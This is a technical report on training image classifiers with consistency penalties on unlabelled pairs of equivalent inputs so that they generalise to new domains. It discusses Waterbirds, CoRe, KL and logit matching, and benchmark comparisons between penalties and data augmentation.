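# Training classifiers to be invariant with unlabelled pairs of equivalent inputs

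## Equivalent inputs, invariance and new domains

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It usually learns from labelled examples, which are inputs that somebody has marked with the right class. Training with equivalent pairs adds pairs of inputs that differ only in something that should not affect the label, such as two photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds. The training procedure penalises the classifier when its outputs for the two inputs differ, so the pairs don't need labels. The aim is for the classifier to learn to ignore backgrounds, even in photographs from places that supplied no training data.

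### A classifier that goes by the background

The usual demonstration of the problem is Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut from one photo collection and pasted onto a background from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, while the water backgrounds show oceans or lakes and the land backgrounds show forests. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, whereas in the test images each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

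Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual method, which minimises average loss on the labelled examples. The network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where random guessing would score 50%.

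Labelled data from the same source may not expose such a mistake. For example, a classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that the training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The background rule gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, and it would do about as well on new images with the same mix. Without the 240 exceptions, the rule would agree with a perfect bird recogniser on every labelled image, so more data of that kind could never distinguish the two. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the exceptions, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%.

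Keeping the exceptions in the training data does not guarantee good test accuracy on every group either. The 2019 network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, scored 31.5% on the worst group without any Waterbirds training. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scored 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background and considerably worse without that instruction, which suggests that the problem was the background rather than an inability to tell the birds apart.

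### Equivalence, content and style

To state what the classifier should have ignored, we need to define precisely when two inputs are the same for the purposes of the task. An equivalence relation, written $x \sim x'$, meets three conditions: every input is equivalent to itself; if $x \sim x'$, then $x' \sim x$; and if $x \sim x'$ and $x' \sim x''$, then $x \sim x''$. Any such relation divides the set of inputs into equivalence classes, which are non-overlapping groups whose members are all equivalent to one another. Equivalence classes differ from the classes that a classifier predicts. For example, one particular gull against every possible background makes up an equivalence class, and the label "waterbird" covers many equivalence classes. *Discriminate-and-Rectify Encoders* (Tacchetti, Voinea and Evangelopoulos, 2017) therefore places such groups between the single example and the class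 that a task asks for.

A convenient way to define an equivalence relation is through a hidden variable. Shaham and Lederman (2015), in *Common Variable Learning and Invariant Representation Learning using Siamese Neural Networks*, do this with three toys that spin independently on turntables. One camera photographs a Yoda figure and a bulldog, and another photographs the bulldog and a bunny. Two snapshots from the first camera are equivalent exactly when the bulldog is at the same angle, whichever way Yoda faces. Snapshots that the two cameras take at the same instant also share the bulldog's angle, so they provide pairs without anyone measuring angles or labelling images.

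For classification the hidden variable is whatever determines the label. Gao and colleagues, in *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023), assume that each input $X$ arises from its content $X^c$ and its style $X^n$, and that the label $Y$ depends on content alone:

$$P(X^c, X^n, X, Y) = P(X^c, X^n)\,P^*(X \mid X^c, X^n)\,P^*(Y \mid X^c).$$

Style includes background, context and pose. A domain is one joint distribution of this form. Only $P(X^c, X^n)$ changes between domains, while the starred factors, which govern how content and style produce an input and how content determines the label, stay fixed. In Waterbirds, for example, the type of bird matches the background in 95% of training images and is unrelated to it in the test images, but a gull is labelled a waterbird in both. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and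 the target domain is where the classifier has to work. Domain generalisation means accuracy on a target domain that supplied no training data.

Two inputs are then equivalent if they have the same content. This definition works only if each input determines its content. If a blurred picture could show either a gull or a crow, it would be equivalent to clear pictures of both, and because equivalence is transitive, pictures of gulls would be equivalent to pictures of crows. Gao and colleagues rule this out for their main theorem by assuming that different contents almost always generate different inputs. The model also excludes some kinds of change between domains. If the target domain used a different definition of "waterbird", $P^*(Y \mid X^c)$ would change, and training on pairs that differ only in background would not correct for that.

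### Invariance and the disagreement rate

A classifier $f$ is exactly invariant if $f(x) = f(x')$ for every equivalent pair. Gao and colleagues require this of the full list of class probabilities. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, track something coarser during training, the fraction of pairs in a batch whose predicted classes differ. For pairs drawn from a distribution $Q$, the corresponding disagreement rate is

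$$d_Q(f) = \Pr_{(x,x') \sim Q}\left[f(x) \neq f(x')\right],$$

where $f(x)$ now stands for the predicted class. A classifier with a low rate is approximately invariant. The choice of output matters: if the probability of "waterbird" drops from 0.99 on water to 0.51 on land, the predicted class stays put and the pair adds nothing to the disagreement rate, although the probabilities are far from invariant.

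The subscript $Q$ matters more, because an average over $Q$ can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of variation, much as 97.3% accuracy hid the 60.0%. Suppose that 95 pairs in 100 vary the lighting and 5 vary the background, and that a classifier changes its answer on every background pair and on no lighting pair. Its average disagreement, the rate over all of $Q$, is 5%, but its rate on background pairs is 100%. Worst-case disagreement is the highest rate among the kinds of pair one cares about or, on the strictest reading, whether the outputs differ on any pair at all.

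Tacchetti and colleagues relax exact invariance differently, by requiring the internal representations of every pair of equivalent inputs to be at most a small distance $\epsilon$ apart. A low disagreement rate is a weaker requirement in one respect, since it allows equivalent inputs to have very different outputs as long as this is rare.

### What pairs add to labels, and labels to pairs

If both inputs in a pair have the same true label, a classifier that puts them in different classes is wrong about at least one of them. A disagreement therefore reveals an error even when the true label is unknown. The background rule, which scored 95% on labelled source images, classifies the two images differently in every pair where the bird's background changes from water to land.

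An experiment by Surner and colleagues comes close to isolating this extra information. They used Waterbirds-100, where every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, and set two tasks, classifying the bird regardless of background and classifying the background regardless of bird. Both tasks divide the training images into the same two classes, so the labels don't show which task is meant. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.9% on birds and 62.7% on backgrounds. These add up to roughly 100%, as one would expect if ERM learned much the same classifier both times, because when bird and background conflict in a test image, the wrong answer to one task is the right answer to the other. With 124 pairs that varied the feature to be ignored, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.3% on birds and 86.7% on backgrounds. This is not a pure test of unlabelled data, since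 the method also uses the classes of the paired images to keep different classes apart. But on the training images those classes were also identical in the two tasks, and the pairs distinguished one task from the other.

Pairs alone, though, are not enough to determine a useful classifier. A classifier that labels every input "landbird" is perfectly invariant but useless. One that sorts birds by wing shape is also invariant to the background, as is one that finds the right two groups but swaps their names. Shaham and Lederman, who have no labels, exclude the constant solution by adding "negative" pairs, whose hidden values probably differ, and requiring their outputs to differ too. In classification, the labelled source examples can exclude the constant solution, and they also determine which name goes with which group. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) use labels to guide prediction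 and the differences within pairs to identify what prediction should disregard.

If an exactly invariant classifier gets one member of an equivalence class right, it gets all of them right, including the gull on backgrounds that nobody photographed. This is why combining invariance with accuracy in one domain can make a classifier accurate in a new one.

### Unlabelled, class-specific and same-class pairs

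Gao and colleagues call a pair "unlabelled" if its members match in what is relevant to every class, and "labelled" if they match only in what is relevant to one named class. These terms do not describe whether the original photograph had a label, so a photograph from the labelled training set can be half of an unlabelled pair. To avoid confusion, this report uses "class-specific" for pairs that match for one class only. Calling a pair unlabelled is the stronger assumption, because a match for all classes implies a match for each of them, while a match for one class does not imply a match for the others.

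If a camera-trap photograph shows a deer with a small bird behind it, pasting only the deer into an empty scene produces a picture that is equivalent to the original for the label "deer" but not for "bird". Penalizing every difference between the classifier's outputs for the two pictures would push the classifier to ignore birds.

Gao and colleagues tested this by inserting a small picture of a second animal into the background of each image in iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs. They measured performance at new camera locations by macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines false alarms and misses and weights every species equally. Adding copy-and-paste images to the training set as ordinary labelled examples gave 28.2. Four penalties that treated the same images as unlabelled pairs, and so matched outputs or features across all classes, gave between 23.9 and 26.3. A penalty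 restricted to the labelled animal gave 29.8. On the photographs without the extra animals, two of the four all-class penalties had improved on plain training with the copy-and-paste images, so the second animal seems to be what made these penalties harmful.

Two inputs of the same class, such as two different dogs, need not be equivalent. *Classification from Pairwise Similarity and Unlabeled Data* (Bao, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) defines same-class pairs by drawing two labelled examples independently and keeping them if their classes match. Such a pair carries information about the label, but its members can differ in content (a corgi and a labrador) and can share a style. Two waterbirds drawn independently from the Waterbirds training set are both on water about 90% of the time. The background rule would give different labels to the two images in fewer than one in ten such pairs, and in none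 on Waterbirds-100.

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan et al., 2020) examines methods that require a classifier's features to have the same distribution in every domain once the class is given. It proves that the true content does not generally satisfy this requirement, so such a method would not find it even with infinite data. This is because a class contains many objects, and their proportions can differ between domains. If one lake has mostly gulls and another mostly grebes, features that describe the birds correctly should be distributed differently at the two lakes. Matching the same object across domains avoids this problem.

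The published names do little to distinguish equivalent pairs from pairs that only share a category. *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) uses "semantic pairs" for two instances of one category, while the "semantic sharing pairs" of Gao and colleagues are equivalent pairs.

### From a sample of pairs to all of them

Training uses a finite sample of pairs, but invariance is a claim about every pair. Gao and colleagues note that how close their training comes to invariance depends on how well the available pairs represent all possible pairs, and Bai and colleagues point out that a large collection may repeat one variation many times and leave others out. Here, "training pairs" means the distribution from which the sample is drawn, and "deployment pairs" means the distribution that links source inputs to the equivalent inputs met in use. Coverage is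 how fully the training pairs include the kinds of variation found in the deployment pairs. The question is when agreement on sampled training pairs, together with accuracy on labelled source data, ensures accuracy in a new domain, and how much this depends on coverage.

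## Training a classifier to agree on pairs

The training data have two parts, labelled source examples and $N$ unlabelled pairs $(x_i, \tilde{x}_i)$. The most direct way to use both is to look for the classifier with the lowest loss on the labelled examples among those that give equal outputs on every sampled pair. Gao and colleagues write this as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^s}\left[-\log \hat P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)=\hat P_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde x_i),\quad i=1,\dots,N.$$

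Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $P^s$ for the source domain and $\hat P_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability the network gives to class $y$. The loss is cross-entropy, which is zero when the right label gets probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, lowers a single number step by step and has no built-in way to respect thousands of equations. Gao and colleagues therefore move the constraints into that number:

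$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^s}\left[-\log \hat P_\theta(y\mid x)\right]+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\theta(x_i,\tilde x_i).$$

The consistency penalty $r_\theta$ is zero when the two outputs match and grows as they move apart. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts relative to the labelled loss. At $\lambda=0$ the pairs have no effect and the method is ordinary ERM.

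### One training step and one pair

In each training step, the program draws a small batch of labelled examples and a small batch of pairs, and runs the network on all of them, with the same parameters for both members of a pair. It averages the cross-entropy over the labelled examples and the penalty, which uses no labels, over the pairs, then adds $\lambda$ times the average penalty to the average cross-entropy. It computes the gradient, the direction in which this total rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way.

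As a toy example, suppose a network classifies two pictures of the same gull, one on bright water and one on darker land. Its last layer reads three features: wing shape, water in the background, and brightness. Their values are $(1, 1, 3)$ for the first picture and $(1, -1, 1)$ for the second. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. If the weights for "waterbird" are $(1, 0.5, 0)$ and those for "landbird" are their negatives, the logits are $(1.5, -1.5)$ on water and $(0.5, -0.5)$ on land. The softmax function, which exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, gives "waterbird" a probability of 95.3% on water and 73.1% on land. The predicted class is the same for both pictures, but the background changed its probability.

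Gao and colleagues compare four penalties for unlabelled pairs. Write $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the two lists of class probabilities, $m$ for their average, $z$ and $\tilde z$ for the logits, and $f$ and $\tilde f$ for the features. Then

$$r^{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{\tilde p_y},\qquad r^{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12\sum_y p_y\log\frac{p_y}{m_y}+\tfrac12\sum_y \tilde p_y\log\frac{\tilde p_y}{m_y},$$

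$$r^{\mathrm{LM}}=\sum_y (z_y-\tilde z_y)^2,\qquad r^{\mathrm{FM}}=\sum_u (f_u-\tilde f_u)^2.$$

The first two are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences, which are standard measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The others match logits and features.

| Penalty | Value for the gull | What can still differ when the penalty is zero |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.170 | Features, and a constant added to every logit |
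| JS | 0.050 | Features, and a constant added to every logit |
| Logit matching | 2 | Features that the last layer ignores, or whose effects cancel |
| Feature matching | 8 | Nothing from the feature layer onwards |

The penalties are on different scales, so a weight that suits one may be far too strong or too weak for another. Unlike JS, KL also depends on the order of the pair, and would be 0.273 with the land picture first.

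### What each penalty leaves free

When a classifier is confident, large changes in its logits barely change its probabilities. Suppose a clearer pair of pictures had logits $(5,-5)$ on water and $(2.5,-2.5)$ on land. The probabilities of "waterbird" would be 99.995% and 99.3%, so the KL penalty would be only 0.006. The background would shift each logit by 2.5 rather than 1, so the logit penalty would rise from 2 to 12.5. A network trained with KL can therefore have a small penalty on easy pairs and still rely on the background, which might change its answer on a blurred gull.

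Logit matching also allows a shortcut in which the network uses one feature to offset another. In the first gull example, if we hold the features fixed, leave out the labelled loss, and take one gradient step of size 0.05 with $\lambda=1$, the "waterbird" weight on water falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The weight on wing shape stays at 1 because wing shape is the same in both pictures, but the weight on brightness goes from 0 to −0.2. The gap between the two "waterbird" logits shrinks from 1 to 0.2, partly because the network now uses brightness to offset the water.

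If the steps continue, the weights settle at 0.25 on water and −0.25 on brightness, and the penalty reaches zero. A change of background at constant brightness would still shift the logit by 0.5, half as much as at the start. So even a three-feature model can agree perfectly on its training pairs and still disagree on pairs that change the background but not the brightness. Adding a second training pair that varied brightness alone would force both weights to zero.

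Feature matching prevents the cancellation, since equal features imply equal logits and equal probabilities. But half of the gull's feature penalty comes from brightness, which doesn't affect the logits. The network can also reduce the penalty without changing its predictions. If it halves every feature and doubles every weight in the last layer, the penalty drops from 8 to 2.

Gao and colleagues compared these four methods, which were all already in use. They trace KL matching to ReLIC, JS matching to AugMix, logit matching to CoRe and feature matching to the causal matching method of Mahajan and colleagues.

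### Groups larger than two

Sometimes many inputs share their content, such as thirty photographs of one person. CoRe, which Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, introduced, penalises the variance of the output within each group:

$$\hat C_\theta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\left(f_\theta(x_i)-\hat\mu_j\right)^2.$$

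The members of a group $S_j$ share a class and an identifier, such as the identity of the person shown. For classification, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is a logit, $\hat\mu_j$ is the group's average logit, and $m$ is the number of groups. An input with no partner forms a group of one and contributes zero. For a pair with logits $a$ and $b$, the inner term is $(a-b)^2/4$, so on pairs alone CoRe is logit matching with a different constant. For a larger group, the inner term is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs of members.

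CoRe can need labels because it groups pictures by class as well as by person. For example, the same person may appear with and without glasses, so when a classifier is trained to recognise glasses, those pictures must go in separate groups. If the identifier already determines the class, grouping by identifier is enough.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen first tested CoRe on detecting glasses. They built five training sets from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each with fewer than 300 pictures of ten people. A small convolutional network trained without the grouping had test errors between 18.1% and 26.0% on people who were not in the training set. With the CoRe penalty, the errors were between 14.8% and 21.5%. There was no deliberate shift, but with only ten people, glasses can easily coincide with something irrelevant, such as a dark background. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises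 large parameters, did not have the same effect because it shrank the differences between people along with those between pictures of one person.

In a second experiment, they created a shift by compressing the training pictures of people with glasses, which lowered the image quality in a way people can barely see. The network had an error of 2% on test pictures with the same association and 65% when the pictures without glasses were compressed instead. They then applied CoRe, grouping pictures of the same person wearing glasses, with 5,000 grouped observations in a training set of 20,000. The error on the reversed test set fell to 28%. The error on the original kind of test picture rose to 13%, because image quality did help to predict glasses in the source domain and the penalty discouraged the network from using it.

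Replacing the groups with two copies of the same photograph at different compression levels reduced the error on the reversed set to 13%. These pairs isolate image quality better than two photographs of one person, which also differ in pose, light and much else. Adding the same copies as ordinary labelled examples made no noticeable difference, because every copy was another low-quality picture of somebody with glasses and, if anything, strengthened the association between low quality and glasses.

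The choice of groups matters in a different way in their experiment on classifying people as men or women. Most people with glasses in the training data were men, while only women wore glasses in the shifted test set. When 500 of the 16,982 observations were grouped, with the groups split evenly between men and women, CoRe cut the error on the shifted set from 38.5% to 24.1%. When all the grouped pictures showed men, the error with CoRe was 35.7%. Penalising the variance across all pictures of the same class, regardless of identity, did not reduce the error on the shifted set, so generic smoothing of outputs does not explain CoRe's gains well. Most of these tests used a five-layer network, which was small even for 2017, but the relative improvement was still about 28% on features from a pretrained Inception network.

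### Hints from the 1990s

The squared difference on a pair is much older than these methods. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) called any known property of the function to be learned a "hint". An invariance hint is the property that the function has equal values on certain pairs of inputs, and the error of a candidate function $g$ on such a pair $(x, x')$ is $(g(x)-g(x'))^2$. He credited the invariance case to his own 1990 paper.

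Abu-Mostafa treated the labelled examples as one more hint. If $E_0$ is the average error on the labelled examples and $E_1,\dots,E_M$ are the average errors on the other hints, training minimises

$$\sum_{m=0}^{M}\alpha_m E_m,$$

where the $\alpha_m$ are weights. With one invariance hint this is the penalised objective from the start of the section, with $\lambda=\alpha_1/\alpha_0$. He also noted that a program can emphasise a hint by drawing more examples of it instead of multiplying its error, and he proposed adaptive schedules, the simplest of which always works next on the hint with the largest error.

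He separated two problems. The algorithm may fail to make the hint errors small, or the hints may be poor, so that small hint errors do not reliably imply a small true error. A better penalty or optimiser helps only with the first problem. The brightness and water weights above illustrate the second, since the error on the training pair was exactly zero.

*Generative Hints* (2025) applies the idea to images. A generative model trained on the input distribution produces artificial images, and the classifier is trained to give the same output on each image before and after a spatial change, a photometric change or a crop. The images don't need labels or have to be real photographs. Abu-Mostafa's earlier artificial inputs were tabular data drawn from random noise.

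### A penalty weight that adapts

A fixed $\lambda$ gives no control over how much disagreement remains at the end of training. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, go back to the constraint. They assume a function $G(x,e)$ that converts an input into the form it would have in domain $e$, for example a tissue image as another hospital's stain would colour it. The ideal classifier has the lowest risk among those with $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for almost every input and every domain. Since exact equality is hard to enforce, they allow a small margin $\gamma$:

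$$\min_f\ R(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f(X),f(G(X,e))\big)\right]\le\gamma\quad\text{for every domain } e.$$

$R(f)$ is the expected classification loss and $d$ is a distance between probability distributions, such as KL.

Training alternates between the network and the weight. The first update lowers the loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty, as before. The second replaces $\lambda$ by

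$$\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{penalty}-\gamma)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\gamma=0.025$ and $\eta=1$, a batch with an average penalty of 0.170 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.145, and a batch with a penalty of 0.010 would lower it by 0.015. The weight keeps growing for as long as the constraint fails, much as Abu-Mostafa's schedule keeps returning to the worst hint. The "hard" constraint is still an average, though, so a classifier can satisfy it and disagree badly on a few pairs.

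Since nobody can usually write $G$ down, Robey and colleagues trained an image-to-image translation network on the training domains and used it to generate the second member of each pair. They compared several uses of these images on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label to a different degree in each of three domains. They held out one domain at a time for testing:

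| Training method | Correlation +90% | +80% | −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Generated images added as labelled data | 72.0 | 50.7 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Penalty with fixed weight | 73.3 | 73.7 | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Penalty with adaptive weight | 73.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

The adaptive weight's entire advantage comes from the domain where the correlation reverses. In that domain, $\lambda$ kept rising until the network met the constraint, while in the other two runs it decayed to zero. With a fixed weight of 1, the penalty stayed well above the margin, so a larger fixed weight might have done as well.

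Results on more realistic data varied. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, the method reached 94.8% against 73.3% for ERM. On FMoW, a satellite-image benchmark, it gained one point (52.3% against 51.3%). On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.6% against 83.0%, gaining more than ten points on sketches but losing 2.6 on art.

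### Penalising disagreement or adding the second input

If $x$ has a known label and $\tilde x$ is equivalent to it, then $\tilde x$ has the same label and can join the training set. This is ordinary data augmentation, and it's the natural alternative to a consistency penalty because both can use the same images. Adding the gull on land as a labelled waterbird pushes its probability up from 73.1% towards 100%. The penalty instead pushes the two probabilities together, and the labelled loss determines where they meet. But augmentation adds each example to the loss separately, so training doesn't use the fact that two of them show the same bird.

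How much that fact is worth can be calculated exactly for linear regression, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, did. They take $N$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each. The outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and every input comes with augmented copies that have the same expected output. Let $d_{\mathrm{aug}}$ be the number of independent directions in which the augmentation moves the inputs. The expected error beyond that of the true function, averaged over the original and augmented inputs, is

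$$\frac{(d-d_{\mathrm{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}\quad\text{with equal outputs required,}\qquad \frac{(d-d_{\mathrm{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N}\quad\text{with the copies added as labelled data,}$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\mathrm{aug}}$.

The first expression follows from the standard least-squares result that each free coefficient fits some of the noise and adds $\sigma^2/N$ to the expected error. If two inputs differ along some direction and must have equal outputs, the coefficient along that direction must be zero. The constraint therefore removes $d_{\mathrm{aug}}$ of the $d$ coefficients. Added data leaves all $d$ coefficients free, and $d'$ measures the noise they still fit in the directions in which augmentation moves the inputs.

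Whether $d'$ is large depends on the augmentation. Yang and colleagues simulate copies that flip the sign of some irrelevant coordinates and double others. Suppose one such coordinate is uncorrelated with the rest and each input has one copy. If the copy flips the sign, $v$ and $-v$ appear with the same output, so their effects cancel and least squares sets the coefficient to zero, as the constraint would. If the copy doubles the coordinate instead, the effects of $v$ and $2v$ don't cancel, and the coordinate adds 0.9 to $d'$. With the simulation's $d=30$, $N=50$ and $\sigma=1$, and with $d_{\mathrm{aug}}=25$, the constrained method has an expected error of $5/50=0.1$. Adding the copies as training data gives an expected error between 0.1 and 0.6. The simulated errors matched the formulas.

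This result is about efficiency with a limited sample. It assumes that the copies have the right expected outputs and that the constraint holds exactly, and it measures error on the same original and augmented inputs. It doesn't cover a new domain with variation that the augmentation never produced.

### Tests on CIFAR-100

Yang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used the same network and training settings with both, trained on 10,000 labelled images and seven random augmentations of each, and averaged the results over five runs. The penalty was the distance between the network's predictions on the original and augmented images.

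| | Added data | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=5$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 69.40 | 62.82 | 68.63 | 70.56 | 70.52 | 68.65 |

Either the penalty or added data gives most of the benefit over the unaugmented network. At its best weight, the penalty adds 7.7 points to the 62.82% at $\lambda=0$, and added data adds 6.6. At $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=20$ the penalty does worse than added data, so a researcher who tried only one of those weights would have concluded that the penalty was the worse method.

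The difference is larger when there are fewer augmentations. They fixed $\lambda$ at 10 and varied the number:

| Augmentations per image | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added data (%) | 67.92 | 69.04 | 69.25 | 69.30 |
| Penalty (%) | 70.06 | 70.77 | 70.74 | 70.31 |

The penalty's advantage shrinks from 2.1 points with one augmentation to 1.0 with fifteen, and a single augmentation with the penalty beats fifteen without it. The shrinking advantage is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theory for two-layer networks. With $\alpha$ augmentations per input, their error bound for added data contains a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/((\alpha+1)N)}$, which falls as $\alpha$ grows and is absent from their bound for the penalised method.

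These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment shows that penalties use augmented data efficiently, but not whether they help in a new domain.

### Five benchmarks with new domains

Gao and colleagues ran that test in 2023. They trained on one set of domains and tested on others, with the same augmented images for every method. At test time, ImageNet-9 puts objects on random backgrounds, and NICO shows animals and vehicles in contexts absent from training. PACS changes the artistic style, iWildCam changes the camera location, and Camelyon changes the hospital. The scores below are for targeted augmentation, meaning changes chosen for each benchmark, such as pasting an animal into a scene from a different camera. The scores are macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

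| Benchmark | ERM | Added data | KL | JS | Logits | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 |
| NICO | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| PACS | 82.8 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 36.5 | 40.3 | 37.1 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| Camelyon | 65.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Average | 71.4 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 78.6 | 79.0 |

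Most of the improvement comes from the augmented images. Adding them as labelled data raises the average by 7.3 points, and KL matching, the best of the four penalties, adds a further 1.4. The further gain comes mainly from iWildCam and Camelyon. On NICO all four penalties score slightly below added data, and on PACS feature matching scores below even plain ERM. Logit matching is level with added data on average, although a 2022 evaluation by Wang and colleagues found squared differences between logits the most effective choice.

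The case for the penalties is even weaker with RandAugment, a generic mixture of rotations, colour changes and similar transformations. Added data averaged 76.6, compared with 77.2 for KL, 76.3 for JS, 76.2 for logit matching and 75.4 for feature matching. KL's small lead comes largely from Camelyon, where its three runs had a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

Camelyon with targeted augmentation is the only case where every penalty clearly helps. Camelyon has only two classes, tumour and no tumour, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, a penalty on all outputs cannot suppress the features of another class in the picture. Their class-specific penalty, logit attribution matching, averaged 81.1 with targeted augmentation.

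Most of the networks in this comparison were modest in size, and the gain may be smaller on stronger ones. On iWildCam, the class-specific penalty added 4.7 points to the comparison's ResNet-50 and 1.6 to a large CLIP model, although the two were also fine-tuned differently.

### Choosing the penalty weight

If $\lambda$ is too small, the classifier keeps any shortcut that lowers the labelled loss. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen illustrate this with points in a plane, where the class depends on the distance from the origin but the angle also predicts it in the training data. Penalty weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1 all performed well on the training set. When the angles changed, the unpenalised classifier had an error of about 58%, and only the weight of 1 brought it close to zero.

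If $\lambda$ is too large, the penalty outweighs the loss on the labels and pushes the network towards giving every input the same output. A larger $\lambda$ also increases the harm from pairs that are not truly equivalent. Yang and colleagues argue that an unlimited weight is reasonable only when the augmentation never changes the label, and that CIFAR-100 needs a finite weight because the augmentations sometimes change it.

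Held-out data from the source domain are a poor guide to choosing $\lambda$. In the image-quality experiment, the useful penalty raised the source error from 2% to 13%, so choosing $\lambda$ by source accuracy would have set it to zero and left the error after the shift at 65%. Gao and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on a separate validation domain for iWildCam and Camelyon, which avoids this problem but requires labelled data from another domain. For the other three benchmarks, they had to use held-out data from the training domain, and the penalties helped least on those three. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, so the tuning may not be the reason.

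Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest taking the largest weight that does not considerably increase the validation loss. They concede that this requires a subjective judgement about how much source accuracy to give up for protection against a shift that may not happen, and in their analysis the right weight grows with the size of the expected shift. Robey and colleagues' adaptive method replaces this judgement with a choice of $\gamma$, the average disagreement to tolerate. $\gamma$ is easier to interpret than $\lambda$, and one can check without labels whether the classifier stays within it on held-out pairs, but only for the kinds of variation that those pairs contain.

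## Making pairs, and pairs that are not fully equivalent

All of these training objectives treat the two members of a pair as equivalent. If the second picture has lost something that the label depends on, the penalty trains the network to ignore what was lost. This error does not show up in the loss, because training can lower the penalty on bad pairs as well as good ones.

### Repeated observations and generic augmentation

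One way to get pairs is to observe the same thing more than once, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen did with photographs of one celebrity. The person stays the same while pose, lighting and background vary. These changes are real, so no program has to simulate them, but nobody controls them, and some may affect the label, as when the person takes off their glasses. The pairs may also lack the change that matters most. For example, two frames taken a second apart by a fixed camera trap usually show the animal in a new pose against the same background.

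Generic augmentation creates the second member of a pair automatically. RandAugment, for example, applies random rotations and colour changes. It requires no knowledge of the task, so people can run it on every image they have. But it transforms the object and the background together, so a gull on water becomes a tilted gull on tilted water. The pair is no longer equivalent if the transformation removes or alters what identifies the class. A crop may cut out the animal, and a colour change may erase the difference between two species of similar shape. Yang and colleagues exclude MixUp, which blends two images into one, from their analysis because it can change an image's meaning so much.

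### Changing one thing on purpose

Targeted augmentation uses knowledge of the task to choose what to change in an input. For example, *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes a way to change the background of camera-trap photographs in iWildCam. A program uses a segmentation mask to select the animal's pixels and copies them onto an empty frame from another camera.

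The choice of empty frames is less obvious. Forest cameras and savannah cameras photograph different species, and this is probably true of new cameras too. Pasting every animal onto every background would train the network to ignore habitat along with the accidental features of each location. One version of the procedure therefore uses only empty frames from cameras that have observed the same species. As a check, *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* compares this rule with pasting only within the same country. The macro F1 scores were 36.5 and 36.7. This is consistent with the species rule preserving habitat, although two rules can reach similar scores for different reasons.

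Applying the species rule requires knowing the species, so nobody could have made these pairs from unlabelled photographs. Once the pairs are made, a penalty could use them without labels.

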